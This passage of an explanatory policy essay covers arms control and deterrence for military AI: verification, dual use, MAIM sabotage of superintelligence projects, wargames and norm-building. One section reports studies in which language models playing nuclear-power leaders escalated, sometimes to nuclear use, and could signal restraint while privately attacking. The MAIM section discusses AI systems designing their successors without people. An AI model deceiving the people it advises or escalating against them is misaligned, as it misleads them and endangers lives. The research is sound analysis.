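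The problem is milder for some limits than for others. Checking a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear bomb, requires visits to a few large plants. Checking a ban on turning freely available fissile material into bombs could require visits to many military bases, because the work is small in scale, quick and easy to disguise as tests of ordinary explosives. AI looks more like bomb-making. A programmer can change software in minutes, so q is high, and the software sits inside the weapons and command systems that armies most want to hide. A country with a free press and privately owned factories also has fewer secrets for inspectors to stumble on, so a deal between an open state and a closed one places a heavier burden on the closed one.

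### Dual use

Most military technology has civilian versions, some much easier to distinguish from it than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) measure a technology's distinguishability and its integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on the object's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert the civilian version. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends on its range of uses and its cost per unit. If distinguishability is low, a rival must inspect more closely to catch cheating, and if integration is also high, that inspection reveals more about the inspected state's armed forces and economy.

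To test this, they built a dataset of the weapons and weapon platforms that states have used in the modern era. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 to make sure it covered everything states had managed to limit. This produced 24 technologies. They split the ones that changed over time into periods, which gave 29 episodes. They rated each episode on both measures and recorded whether states reached an agreement and how they monitored it. Counting their results gives this table.

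| | Easy to tell military from civilian | Hard to tell military from civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Niche | 2 episodes, agreements in both | 6 episodes, agreements in 3 |
| Widespread | 16 episodes, agreements in all, though in 3 the victors of a war imposed the terms | 5 episodes, 1 agreement, with no means of verification |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. The only agreement there is the Biological Weapons Convention. By Vaynman and Volpe's own assessment, 23 episodes strongly support their theory, one moderately supports it and five are neutral.

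The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies that changed categories. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, and the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to improvements in what each side could observe for itself. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence analysts credited the differences between the missiles and the space rockets, not better satellites. On either explanation, the two sides reached a deal once they could check compliance from outside.

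By contrast, once the same spacecraft could repair or sabotage a satellite, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators kept asking the Americans to add the space shuttle to the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it was harmless.

Some of the classifications behind the totals are questionable. Chemical weapons and biotechnology since 1953 have identical ratings, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, niche use in the armed forces and widespread use in the economy. But Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology in the dead zone and chemical weapons among the niche technologies, reasoning that few military units use chemical weapons. Had they put chemical weapons in the dead zone too, it would contain a treaty with intrusive inspections, contrary to their theory. Motor vehicles count as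 strong support for the theory although the dataset records no attempt to limit them, so the lack of an agreement may only mean that nobody wanted one.

AI is not among the 24 technologies. An appendix explains that Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as engines and satellite navigation, partly because including them would have made the theory look stronger than it is. Their view that AI belongs in the dead zone is therefore a forecast. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any difference hidden in the code, and they expect states to refuse access to that code because many of their other systems share it. They recommend limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess.

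They deliberately hold politics constant, but politics can matter a good deal. Vaynman takes it up in a later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). According to the New Books Network's summary, she argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. Such uncertainty can lead rivals to doubt a promise, but apparently it can also give them a reason to seek an agreement.

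### Ways to verify a limit on AI

Inspectors have usually relied on things they could measure. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart with a device that read the neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses this example to show that AI has no comparable test that can reveal a harmful outcome before it happens. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a neural network's internal parts to work out how it reaches its outputs, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that AI experts in general would accept. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and point to confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about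 military AI research, as an alternative.

Inspectors could check which program was on a weapon on the day of their visit, but not what the owner would load after they left, and one update can change thousands of weapons at once. The CNAS report considers installing a device that alerts inspectors to any change, or building the permitted program into a chip that nobody can rewrite. Alerts could be dangerous, because an innocent update on the eve of a crisis would look like cheating. A fixed chip would also stop the owner from repairing faults. And if Fujimoto and Benz are right, inspectors who could read the whole program might still disagree about how it would behave in battle.

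States could instead limit external features such as size, range, endurance or payload. If they feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, whether autonomous or remotely piloted. Satellites, spies or captured wreckage could then reveal a breach without anyone examining the code. Several Cold War treaties similarly banned classes of missile regardless of the warhead they carried. But external features cannot show whether a human chose the target, so an army would also have to give up remotely piloted drones it wants to keep. Soldiers can also attach a grenade to a shop-bought drone, so an empty arsenal is weaker evidence of compliance than it would be for ballistic missiles.

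With attack logs, inspectors would check conduct rather than equipment. A command system would record who approved each target, when, and on what information. To protect its secrets, the state could keep the records and give an international body only a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the record. After a disputed strike, the state would release only that strike's record, and investigators would check it against the code. A match would prove that nobody had changed the record since the state deposited the fingerprint, but not that the record was originally accurate or that the state had not flown other drones without logs. A drone that destroys itself would also have to transmit its record first, and jamming would block the transmission where autonomy is most useful.

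Investigators could learn more from the logs of decision-support systems. If officers had approved hundreds of recommendations within seconds, investigators would have good reason to doubt that anyone had checked them. But a ten-minute delay would not prove that the officer had spent the time thinking. Vaynman and Volpe also acknowledge that, with any check on conduct, other states can respond only after the damage is done.

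Some conduct is visible without logs. States could set rules for how uncrewed warships behave near other ships, and the crews of the other ships could see whether the warships followed the rules.

A few companies make the most advanced AI chips, and the large data centres that train the biggest models are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. Controls on chips could slow the spread of a capability that depends on them. In 2020 the United States was able to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan because the factories there used American equipment. Such controls also encourage the target country to build its own chip industry, and more efficient methods may reduce the number of chips that a given capability requires. Counting chips would show how much computing a state could do but not what it was for, since the same data centre can train a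 translation program or a targeting program. It would show almost nothing about drones, because the software that recognises a vehicle can run on a small commercial chip. Hardware checks therefore suit limits on very large models better than limits on any of the three uses compared here.

### The three uses rated

The ratings below are judgements based on the tests above, and the one for nuclear launch needs explaining. Scharre and Lamberth expect that an adversary could not observe a limit on AI in nuclear command. By Vaynman and Volpe's reasoning, inspection should be tolerable because few civilian systems resemble a launch system, as it was for civilian nuclear plants. But their measure counts how many other capabilities an inspector might see, not how sensitive the inspected system is, and no state will let a rival examine the system that would order its retaliation.

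In the formula above, however, the limit needs no monitoring if the gain from cheating is small enough. With q at 0.1, the deal would hold even with m at zero if G were 20 instead of 75. Limits on autonomous drones and decision-support systems most need verification but are least likely to get it, because the gain from cheating is large and breaches are hard to see.

| | Military value | Visibility of breaches | Dual use | Number of actors |
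|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can launch nuclear weapons | Low for most states, higher for one that could lose its missiles in minutes | Very low, since the system is secret | Low, although software that sorts warning data has civilian relatives | Nine nuclear-armed states |
| Autonomous drones | High, especially under jamming | Low: others can see a strike but often not whether a human chose the target | High: civilian drones, cameras and chips | Many states, and armed groups |
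| Decision-support systems | High, because they find targets faster | Very low without logs: a strike looks the same whoever suggested the target | High: much of the software resembles civilian data analysis | Several armed forces now, potentially many more |

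## When to rely on deterrence, and how it fails

Deterrence needs no treaty, inspectors or consent from the other side, so governments often fall back on it when they cannot verify compliance with a limit. But a state cannot punish a breach it never notices, and breaches of limits on all three uses of AI compared above are hard to detect.

### Staying ahead, threatening and defending

Officials use the word "deterrence" for policies that work in different ways. One is staying ahead, in which a state builds better military AI than its rivals so that they will not dare to attack it. This may prevent a war, but it puts no limit on anyone's use of AI and gives rivals a reason to build faster. The lead also makes it harder to reassure rivals, because a promise that binds a government today may mean little once AI has made the country strong enough to break it without consequences. Patell and Guest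 call this the "power shift" problem. A rival that expects such a lead to become permanent might attack before it does.

A state can threaten to retaliate against a particular use of AI, such as an autonomous drone attack on its cities. Or it can defend itself well enough to make the attack fail, for example by jamming the drones or shooting them down. Unlike threats, defences also work against a stray drone or an unknown attacker.

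Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, distinguishes deterring the development of a military AI capability from deterring its use. She expects development to be much harder to deter. A government cannot easily forbid something nobody can yet describe, and it may not know which signs would show that a rival was close to building it. If everyone believes the capability would bring an enormous advantage, no available threat may be big enough to stop them from pursuing it. Deterring specific uses in specific situations is more realistic.

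### A test for threats

Lonergan summarises the conditions for an effective threat set out by Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work shaped nuclear strategy. The rival must understand the threat, believe it, and stand to lose something it values if the threat is carried out. It must also believe that it will escape punishment if it complies. For military AI, a state therefore needs a limit its rival knows about, a way to detect breaches and identify who committed them, a credible threat, and some way to assure the rival that it will not be punished for complying.

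Most of these conditions fit into one inequality. Let a be the chance that the threatening state notices the act and identifies who did it, q the chance that it then carries out the threat, K the cost it imposes, and G what the rival gains from the act. (In Coe and Vaynman's formula, q meant something else.) The threat deters if

a × q × K > G.

Suppose that q = 0.8, K = 10 and G = 5. The threat works if a is above 0.625.

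| | a | q | K | a × q × K | Enough to deter when G = 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker easy to identify | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 7.2 | Yes |
| Attacker hard to identify | 0.3 | 0.8 | 10 | 2.4 | No |
| Attacker hard to identify, heavier punishment | 0.3 | 0.6 | 25 | 4.5 | No |

The last row shows why a state cannot always make up for poor attribution by threatening harsher retaliation. A threat to start a major war over one drone strike is frightening but hard to believe, so q falls as K rises.

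Defences that stop a fraction f of attacks reduce the rival's expected gain from G to (1 − f) × G. In the second row, where the threat is worth 2.4, stopping a little over half of the attacks would be enough to deter the rival. A state that cannot tell whose drones are attacking it may therefore do better to spend on interceptors than on missiles for retaliation.

The inequality leaves out assurance, which can be added by letting w be the chance that the rival is punished even though it kept to the limit. The rival then has a reason to comply only if (a × q − w) × K > G. In the first row, a × q is 0.72, so the threat stops working once w passes 0.22. That could happen if the threatening state blamed the wrong country or mistook a malfunction for an attack. Military AI makes both errors more likely, and even a strong and resolute state can make them.

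The same inequality shows the problem with handing retaliation to machines. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which found that automation may make nuclear threats more credible, because leaders have less chance to back down. That raises q. But Lonergan warns that autonomy can undermine reassurance if a rival cannot be sure that people could call the machines off, and that raises w. Russia has designed a weapon along these lines called Status-6, which an older RAND paper describes as a nuclear-armed underwater drone. It would cross the ocean and find its own way past American defences to strike the coast, presumably after an American attack had destroyed the Kremlin. It needs to be autonomous because communicating with anything deep underwater is difficult.

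The inequality is a simplification, because leaders do not know these numbers and may misjudge them, and some acts bring domestic rewards that foreign governments do not see. It is best used to find the weakest part of a threat.

### Why armies did not use gas on each other

Poison gas is the usual example of successful deterrence against a weapon. The main European powers all used it in the First World War. They had it ready in the Second but did not use it against each other on the battlefield.

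The Allied threats met most of the conditions. In May 1942 Winston Churchill announced that Britain would use gas on military targets in Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. In June 1943 Franklin Roosevelt threatened to retaliate in kind and gave an assurance that the United States would not use gas first. A gas attack on an army is easy to see, and there would have been little doubt about who had launched it. Germany's chemists had also discovered nerve agents, which were far deadlier than anything the Allies had. German experts wrongly believed that the Allies might have them too, which may have helped deter Hitler.

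British documents also support this explanation. When Churchill asked his military chiefs in July 1944 to consider using gas on Germany, their planners advised against it because they thought gas would slow the Allied armies in France and expose British civilians to retaliation.

But the threat of retaliation does not fully explain this restraint. In the summer of 1940 Britain had little gas with which to retaliate, and Germany still did not use any against it. Britain planned to spray gas on German troops if they landed on its beaches, whether or not Germany had used it first. By early 1945 the Nazi leaders had little left to lose, so that threat should have lost much of its force, yet they held back.

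One rival explanation is a norm against gas. Revulsion at it was widespread after the First World War, and the 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited its use. The norm may have kept gas out of many discussions before anyone calculated its benefits. But the British plan of 1940 suggests that the norm would have given way in an emergency.

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro proposed another explanation in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995). He compared gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities. States had reasons to fear retaliation in all three cases and had agreed rules on both submarines and gas, but only the restraint on gas lasted. Legro attributed the difference to each armed service's organisational culture, meaning its settled beliefs about how to fight. Germany's navy saw submarine raids on shipping as a good way to win, and Britain's air force believed in strategic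 bombing, so both pushed against the limits. No major army had built its way of fighting around gas, and German officers, who relied on fast-moving attacks, saw it as a hindrance.

The comparison is useful because all three cases involve the same states and the same war, but three weapons are a small sample. The other two causes may also have partly shaped culture. Officers may have neglected gas because it was disreputable, or because they expected the enemy to retaliate with it. The evidence suggests that threats mattered most when leaders were tempted to use gas, and that deterrence was easier because few officers wanted the weapon.

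Legro's argument suggests that deterrence is more likely to work for some military uses of AI than for others. Officers have commanded nuclear forces for decades and may not want to let a machine decide whether to launch. An army that has created drone units, trained their crews and promoted their commanders is in the position the German navy was in with its submarines. A threat against that army would have to outweigh both the drones' usefulness and the influence of the people who believe in them.

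### Cyber operations

Poison gas is an example of deterrence during a war, when everyone knew who the enemy was. Deterrence has a worse record against cyber operations, which mostly take place below the level of war. Lonergan writes that great powers have struggled to deter hostile hacking in general but have had more success deterring specific attacks in certain contexts.

Slow attribution is one reason deterrence fails. In June 2017 Russia released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine that spread to companies around the world and cost them billions of dollars. The United States and Britain did not publicly blame Russia until February 2018. RAND used the same problem in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times with different participants. Each group had to advise the American president on how to respond to a massive cyberattack before the government knew who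 was behind it.

Better attribution would not be enough, however, because the punishments are usually small. In April 2021 the United States blamed Russian intelligence for breaking into government networks through software made by the company SolarWinds and announced sanctions, but Russian spying continued. Suppose the information from such an operation is worth 1, the victim identifies the spy 90% of the time, and half of those cases lead to a punishment of 2. The expected punishment is 0.9, so spying is still worthwhile. A threat of much heavier punishment would not be believable, since most governments spy on each other.

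Threats seem to work better against attacks that would cause severe damage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that no rival has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never said exactly what would provoke a response. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive attack could lead to a nuclear reply. The lack of an attack is weak evidence by itself, because rivals may have had no reason to attempt one. But Russian hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, so they had the skill, and they chose a victim less able to punish Russia.

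Uses of AI below the level of war would probably follow the same pattern. A threat might prevent an AI-directed attack on a country's hospitals, but it would be much less likely to stop a rival from probing air defences with autonomous drones or using AI to steal military plans, because each incident would be too small to justify a serious response.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most ambitious proposal for deterrence concerns superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. Rivals could begin with spying and covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. The paper argues that states would be tempted to sabotage such projects anyway, because a state with sole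 control of superintelligence might be able to disarm all the others. It proposes to make deterrence stable by ensuring that every state knows what would provoke an attack and how far it would go.

The main red line for Hendrycks and Khoja, both at the Center for AI Safety, is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors with no people involved in the research. They argue that sabotage is feasible because the data centres behind advanced AI are hard to hide. In September 2025 they also described security at most AI companies as lax and supply chains for the best chips as fragile. To keep deterrence stable, they recommend talks about red lines, agreed escalation steps, inspections, and a commitment not to protect AI projects so heavily that rivals take it as a hostile act.

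MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear states do not attack because the victim could still destroy them. But nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas MAIM stops a project before it succeeds, so in the terms used above it works more like a defence than a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They conclude that it does not depend on attribution, because a state that expects its project to fail has less reason to start, whoever does the sabotage.

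In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a problem with deterrence by sabotage. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or rivals sabotage it, so it might as well try. Suppose success is worth V, the project costs C, and sabotage works with probability s. Trying is worthwhile if (1 − s) × V > C. If V is 100 and C is 5, sabotage would have to work more than 95% of the time to make the project a bad bet. David Abecassis made a similar objection, that the losses from sabotage would be too small to deter a determined rival.

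Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop the project. A rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and threats aimed at the riskiest methods could push it towards safer ones. If the rival refused to negotiate, that would also reveal its intentions. The reply is partly convincing, because if protection raised C from 5 to 30, sabotage would need to work only 70% of the time. But protection also makes sabotage less likely to work, so the rival's spending could strengthen or weaken the deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja also lower the aim from preventing superintelligence to delaying it.

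Other critics doubt that rivals could see enough of each other's AI work for deterrence to hold. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the United States and China could miss the advance that matters, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and sabotage it. Abecassis added that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also argue that poor visibility would make the race dangerous even without MAIM. That is true, but MAIM commits a state to act on uncertain information when it could otherwise wait for more.

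*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects become hard to sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Good behaviour by governments may not prevent this, because companies have ordinary reasons to protect their models from thieves, and a data centre that keeps out criminals will also keep out some saboteurs.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Oscar Delaney questioned whether one state could get far enough ahead to dominate, since the United States and China seemed only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a recursion could very quickly turn a small lead into a huge one. This is the most important disagreement, because states have much less reason to bomb each other's data centres if none of them can get a decisive advantage. Nobody has observed a recursion, so both sides are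 relying on forecasts.

Rehman and his colleagues also call threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja regard such threats as self-defence, arguing that seeking total dominance is the real aggression. They admit that governments do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but expect opinion to change. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja assume states cannot trust each other with superintelligence, without considering whether a state could deliberately earn that trust.

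Some critics have suggested alternatives. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, so that rivals would gain less from attacking it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Both proposals work by reducing G and w, whereas MAIM relies on the power to do damage. They also conflict with MAIM, because rivals cannot easily sabotage a resilient AI industry.

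MAIM would do little about the three uses of AI compared here, whatever its merits for superintelligence. Autonomous drones, for example, do not depend on a single large project that a rival could sabotage.

### What war games show about escalation

Deterrence can also fail when a small incident escalates into a war. An article from the US National Defense University Press (2023) separates accidental escalation from inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts on purpose but does not realise that the other side will see the act as an escalation. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* uses the term "flash wars" for the common fear that the speed of autonomous weapons will cause escalation before people can intervene. Researchers have used games to study this risk because no war has tested it.

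*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and her colleagues at RAND, describes the best-known wargame on this subject. Players fought over East Asia in a scenario where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, published an account of the players' moves.

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI command system, with little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
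2. Japan and the United States held a naval exercise and set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy. China only watched.
3. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines.
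5. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which withdrew, and declared victory. The American players said that they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame, but the players' moves suggest that misunderstanding was at least as much to blame. China's players may have thought that sinking uncrewed ships was a mild step because nobody died, but their opponents responded by killing a crew. Players on both sides also changed their machines' autonomy settings to signal resolve, yet China did not react when its opponents did so. RAND found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because a state that risks its own people looks more committed.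 Japan and the United States had people making the decisions and machines on the front line. RAND considers this the less escalatory arrangement, but it also let China choose when to escalate.

This was one game, and its players were imagining technology that neither side had deployed on that scale. It can show how a crisis might go wrong, but not how likely that is.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, used a larger group of 214 people with national security backgrounds, divided into 48 teams that advised the American president in a crisis near Taiwan. In the first move, the researchers varied how accurate a new AI weapon was and how well its crew was trained. In the second, the weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia, and the teams chose a response to a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo. Neither accuracy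 nor training had a significant effect on the teams' choices, but China's intentions did. This suggests that after an accident, a government's view of its rival's intentions may matter more than the technical details, so a quick, believable explanation could be valuable.

Other games have replaced people with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which eight copies of a model acted as countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions. All five models escalated, in some runs as far as nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no predictable pattern. Lamparth and colleagues gave three of OpenAI's models the same crisis as their human teams. The models made choices similar to people's on about half of the 21 actions, but they behaved much the same whether told to play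 pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths".

In Payne's longer experiment, three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, for 329 turns in total. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, so a model could promise restraint and still attack. The program sometimes replaced an action with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose action it had changed. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides' threats were credible. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever gave in or withdrew.

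If leaders behaved like this, raising q in the inequality could be counterproductive. But these were models playing games that always ended with a winner, which rewards holding out more than real crises usually do. Their behaviour also depended heavily on the set-up. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. The results are better evidence about the risk of using such models as military advisers than about how human leaders respond to threats.

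In one role-playing game, people act as governments and companies racing to build powerful AI. Governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying its system, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The game's developers said this worry had grown over time. MAIM's supporters want to make such military action predictable, and a policy of staying ahead could also provoke it.

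### What the great powers rely on now

American, Chinese and Russian leaders mostly talk about staying ahead. The Belfer Center group quotes Donald Trump's promise to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence" and Xi Jinping's call for complete self-reliance in AI. In 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI and issued one on removing barriers to American leadership. The Pentagon is developing groups of uncrewed aircraft to fly with crewed ones, and the navy wants to connect all its sensors to all its weapons. China plans to finish modernising its armed forces by 2035, and its laws require companies to help the security services when asked.

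Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". In 2020 he claimed that Russia could not secure its future without AI, hypersonic weapons and other new technologies. In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, Laird (2020) considers such forecasts exaggerated, but a rival has to consider that Putin may believe them. Status-6 suggests that Russia also relies on AI to make its nuclear retaliation more certain.

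No leader said in these statements which use of AI by a rival would bring retaliation. The great powers have general deterrence, since each could do terrible damage to the others, but the leaders' silence means they have little deterrence aimed at particular uses of AI. The understandings Trump and Xi reached in 2026 may help with assurance, which a policy of staying ahead tends to weaken.

### Where a threat is worth making, and signs that it is failing

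A threat against a particular use of AI is worth making if the use is deliberate, visible and destructive enough to justify a serious response, such as a neighbour's mass attack on a capital city with autonomous drones. It is not worth making against a commander who lets officers approve targets without checking them, because nobody outside would know. Threatening a state for automating its nuclear launch may even backfire, because the threat would add to the fear of surprise attack that tempts the state to automate.

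A government that does rely on a threat should watch for signs that one of its terms has changed.

- The rival commits small breaches and nothing happens to it. Each one lowers its estimate of q, and the next breach may be bigger.
- Investigators take longer to establish who was responsible for an incident, or allies stop accepting their findings. Attackers will notice that a has fallen.
- Officials keep announcing heavier punishments for the same act. This usually means that the lighter ones did not work, and the heavier ones may be harder to believe.
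- The rival's armed forces start training units for the forbidden use and promoting their commanders. It may still be complying, but G is growing and so is the group that wants to break the limit.
- The rival disperses or hides its forces, or gives machines more authority to respond. These are signs that it expects an attack whatever it does, so the problem is assurance and a stronger threat would make it worse.
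- Both sides treat attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft as routine. In RAND's game this was the last stage before people died.
- The rival stops explaining its accidents, or its explanations no longer convince anyone, so that the next malfunction may look like an attack.

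## How to build a norm, and how to tell whether it holds

A threat does little to prevent a breach that nobody sees or that is too small to punish. A norm can still have some effect in these cases, because an officer who thinks a practice is wrong may refuse to take part in it when no foreign government is watching. A president can also announce a norm in an afternoon, without a parliamentary vote or inspectors. But the announcement looks much the same whether or not the armed forces intend to change anything, so a government that relies on the norm needs some way to tell whether they do.

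### How a rule catches on

Political scientists usually start from Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), which describes the life cycle of a norm. It begins when "norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade governments that a tolerated practice is unacceptable. Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, saw thousands of wounded soldiers lying without care after the Battle of Solferino in 1859, and his campaign led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. If the entrepreneurs win over enough governments, a "cascade" follows, in which other states adopt the rule largely because their peers have. These states want to look respectable, and may sign without any pressure from their own citizens. The cycle ends with "internalisation", when lawyers, officials and officers follow the rule out of habit and stop arguing about it.

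Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. The norm also needs its "critical states", the ones whose refusal would defeat its purpose. In one of their examples, the campaign against anti-personnel landmines, about 60 states, close to a third of the total, supported a ban by May 1997. They included Britain and France, which had made mines themselves. That December, 122 states signed a treaty, but the United States, Russia and China, which had some of the largest stockpiles, did not.

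The one-third figure is a weak guide. It comes from a handful of cases, and the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much can depend on one early follower. Suppose that ten states each wait until a certain number of others have joined. The first needs none, the second needs one, and so on up to the tenth, which needs nine. The first state joins, then the second, and eventually all ten. If the second state needs two others instead of one, only the first joins. Because the two groups have nearly identical attitudes, a campaign that looks hopeless may need only one more government to succeed.

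Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups that has campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2013, is the obvious norm entrepreneur for military AI. The critical states for a rule on nuclear launch are the nine with nuclear weapons, and there are far more for a rule on drones.

### Practice can set the standard

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss think the life cycle leaves out where many norms come from. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), they argue that armed forces also make norms by designing, testing and using weapons, even if nobody proposes one. Once a way of working becomes routine, the people involved come to see it as appropriate. Diplomats who later debate how much human control is enough then start from what armies already do.

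Their best evidence comes from air defence systems, which armies have given automatic modes for decades because missiles arrive so fast. Bode and Tom Watts studied 28 of these systems for *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) and found that operators often had too little time, and too little understanding of the system and the situation, to do more than approve what the computer proposed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later reported that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software, but armies went on buying and using the system.

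If Bode and Huelss are right, every year of use lowers the standard that a later agreement could set, and a government that wants to know the current norm should read training manuals before speeches. Air defence is a favourable case for their argument, though, because its targets are mostly missiles and aircraft, and an army that accepts automation against a missile has not necessarily accepted it against people on foot. States can also follow a practice without approving of it. A practice is becoming a norm when states defend it openly, copy it and write it into doctrine, and secret practices are hard to copy. The quiet tolerance of Ukraine's autonomous weapons that Chesterman describes is an intermediate case, since governments have neither condemned the practice nor defended it as proper for everyone.

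### What a breach does to a norm

States break most norms sooner or later. Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn, in *Why international norms disappear sometimes* (2012), argued that unpunished violations can spread until the norm is gone. Sarah Percy and Wayne Sandholtz replied in *Why norms rarely die* (2022) that scholars are too quick to declare norms dead. When a state breaks a norm, others argue with it about what the rule requires, and the rule usually changes as a result. Norms that seem to vanish have often become obsolete or been replaced by others that serve the same broader principle.

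In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that when a state breaks a rule but defends itself by claiming an exception, its defence confirms the rule. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann argue in *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020) that a dispute over whether a norm applies to a particular case can strengthen it, while a dispute over whether the norm is right at all tends to weaken it.

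Survival can be a weak test of a norm, however, as submarine warfare shows. In 1936 the naval powers restated the old rule protecting the crews of merchant ships. During the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all ordered sinkings without warning. At the Nuremberg trials the judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rule, but they did not base his sentence on it, partly because the Allies had done the same. The rule survived the war on paper, though it had protected few merchant crews.

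The same could happen to human control of weapons. Almost no government says it opposes the idea, so the phrase will probably survive. But its requirements could weaken until an officer who clicks "approve" every few seconds counts as being in control. Bode and Huelss would then be right that practice had stripped the norm of its content, even though it had not died, as Percy and Sandholtz would correctly point out.

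### Cyber operations and satellite tests

Two recent efforts to build norms for military technology without a treaty show what helps. In July 2015 experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on a report containing 11 voluntary rules for state behaviour in cyberspace. For example, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure or let criminals use their territory for attacks. The UN General Assembly endorsed the report without a vote on 23 December 2015, the same day that hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine.

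Breaches continued, including the NotPetya attack of 2017, and that year a new group of experts failed to agree on a report. But a working group open to every UN member reaffirmed the rules by consensus in 2021, and in 2025 governments agreed to create a permanent forum for them. By October 2026 the forum was in dispute. Russia had proposed a resolution that favoured a binding treaty centred on national sovereignty, France called Russia's conduct incompatible with the principles it preached, and Ukraine accused Moscow of trying to control or paralyse the forum from outside, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

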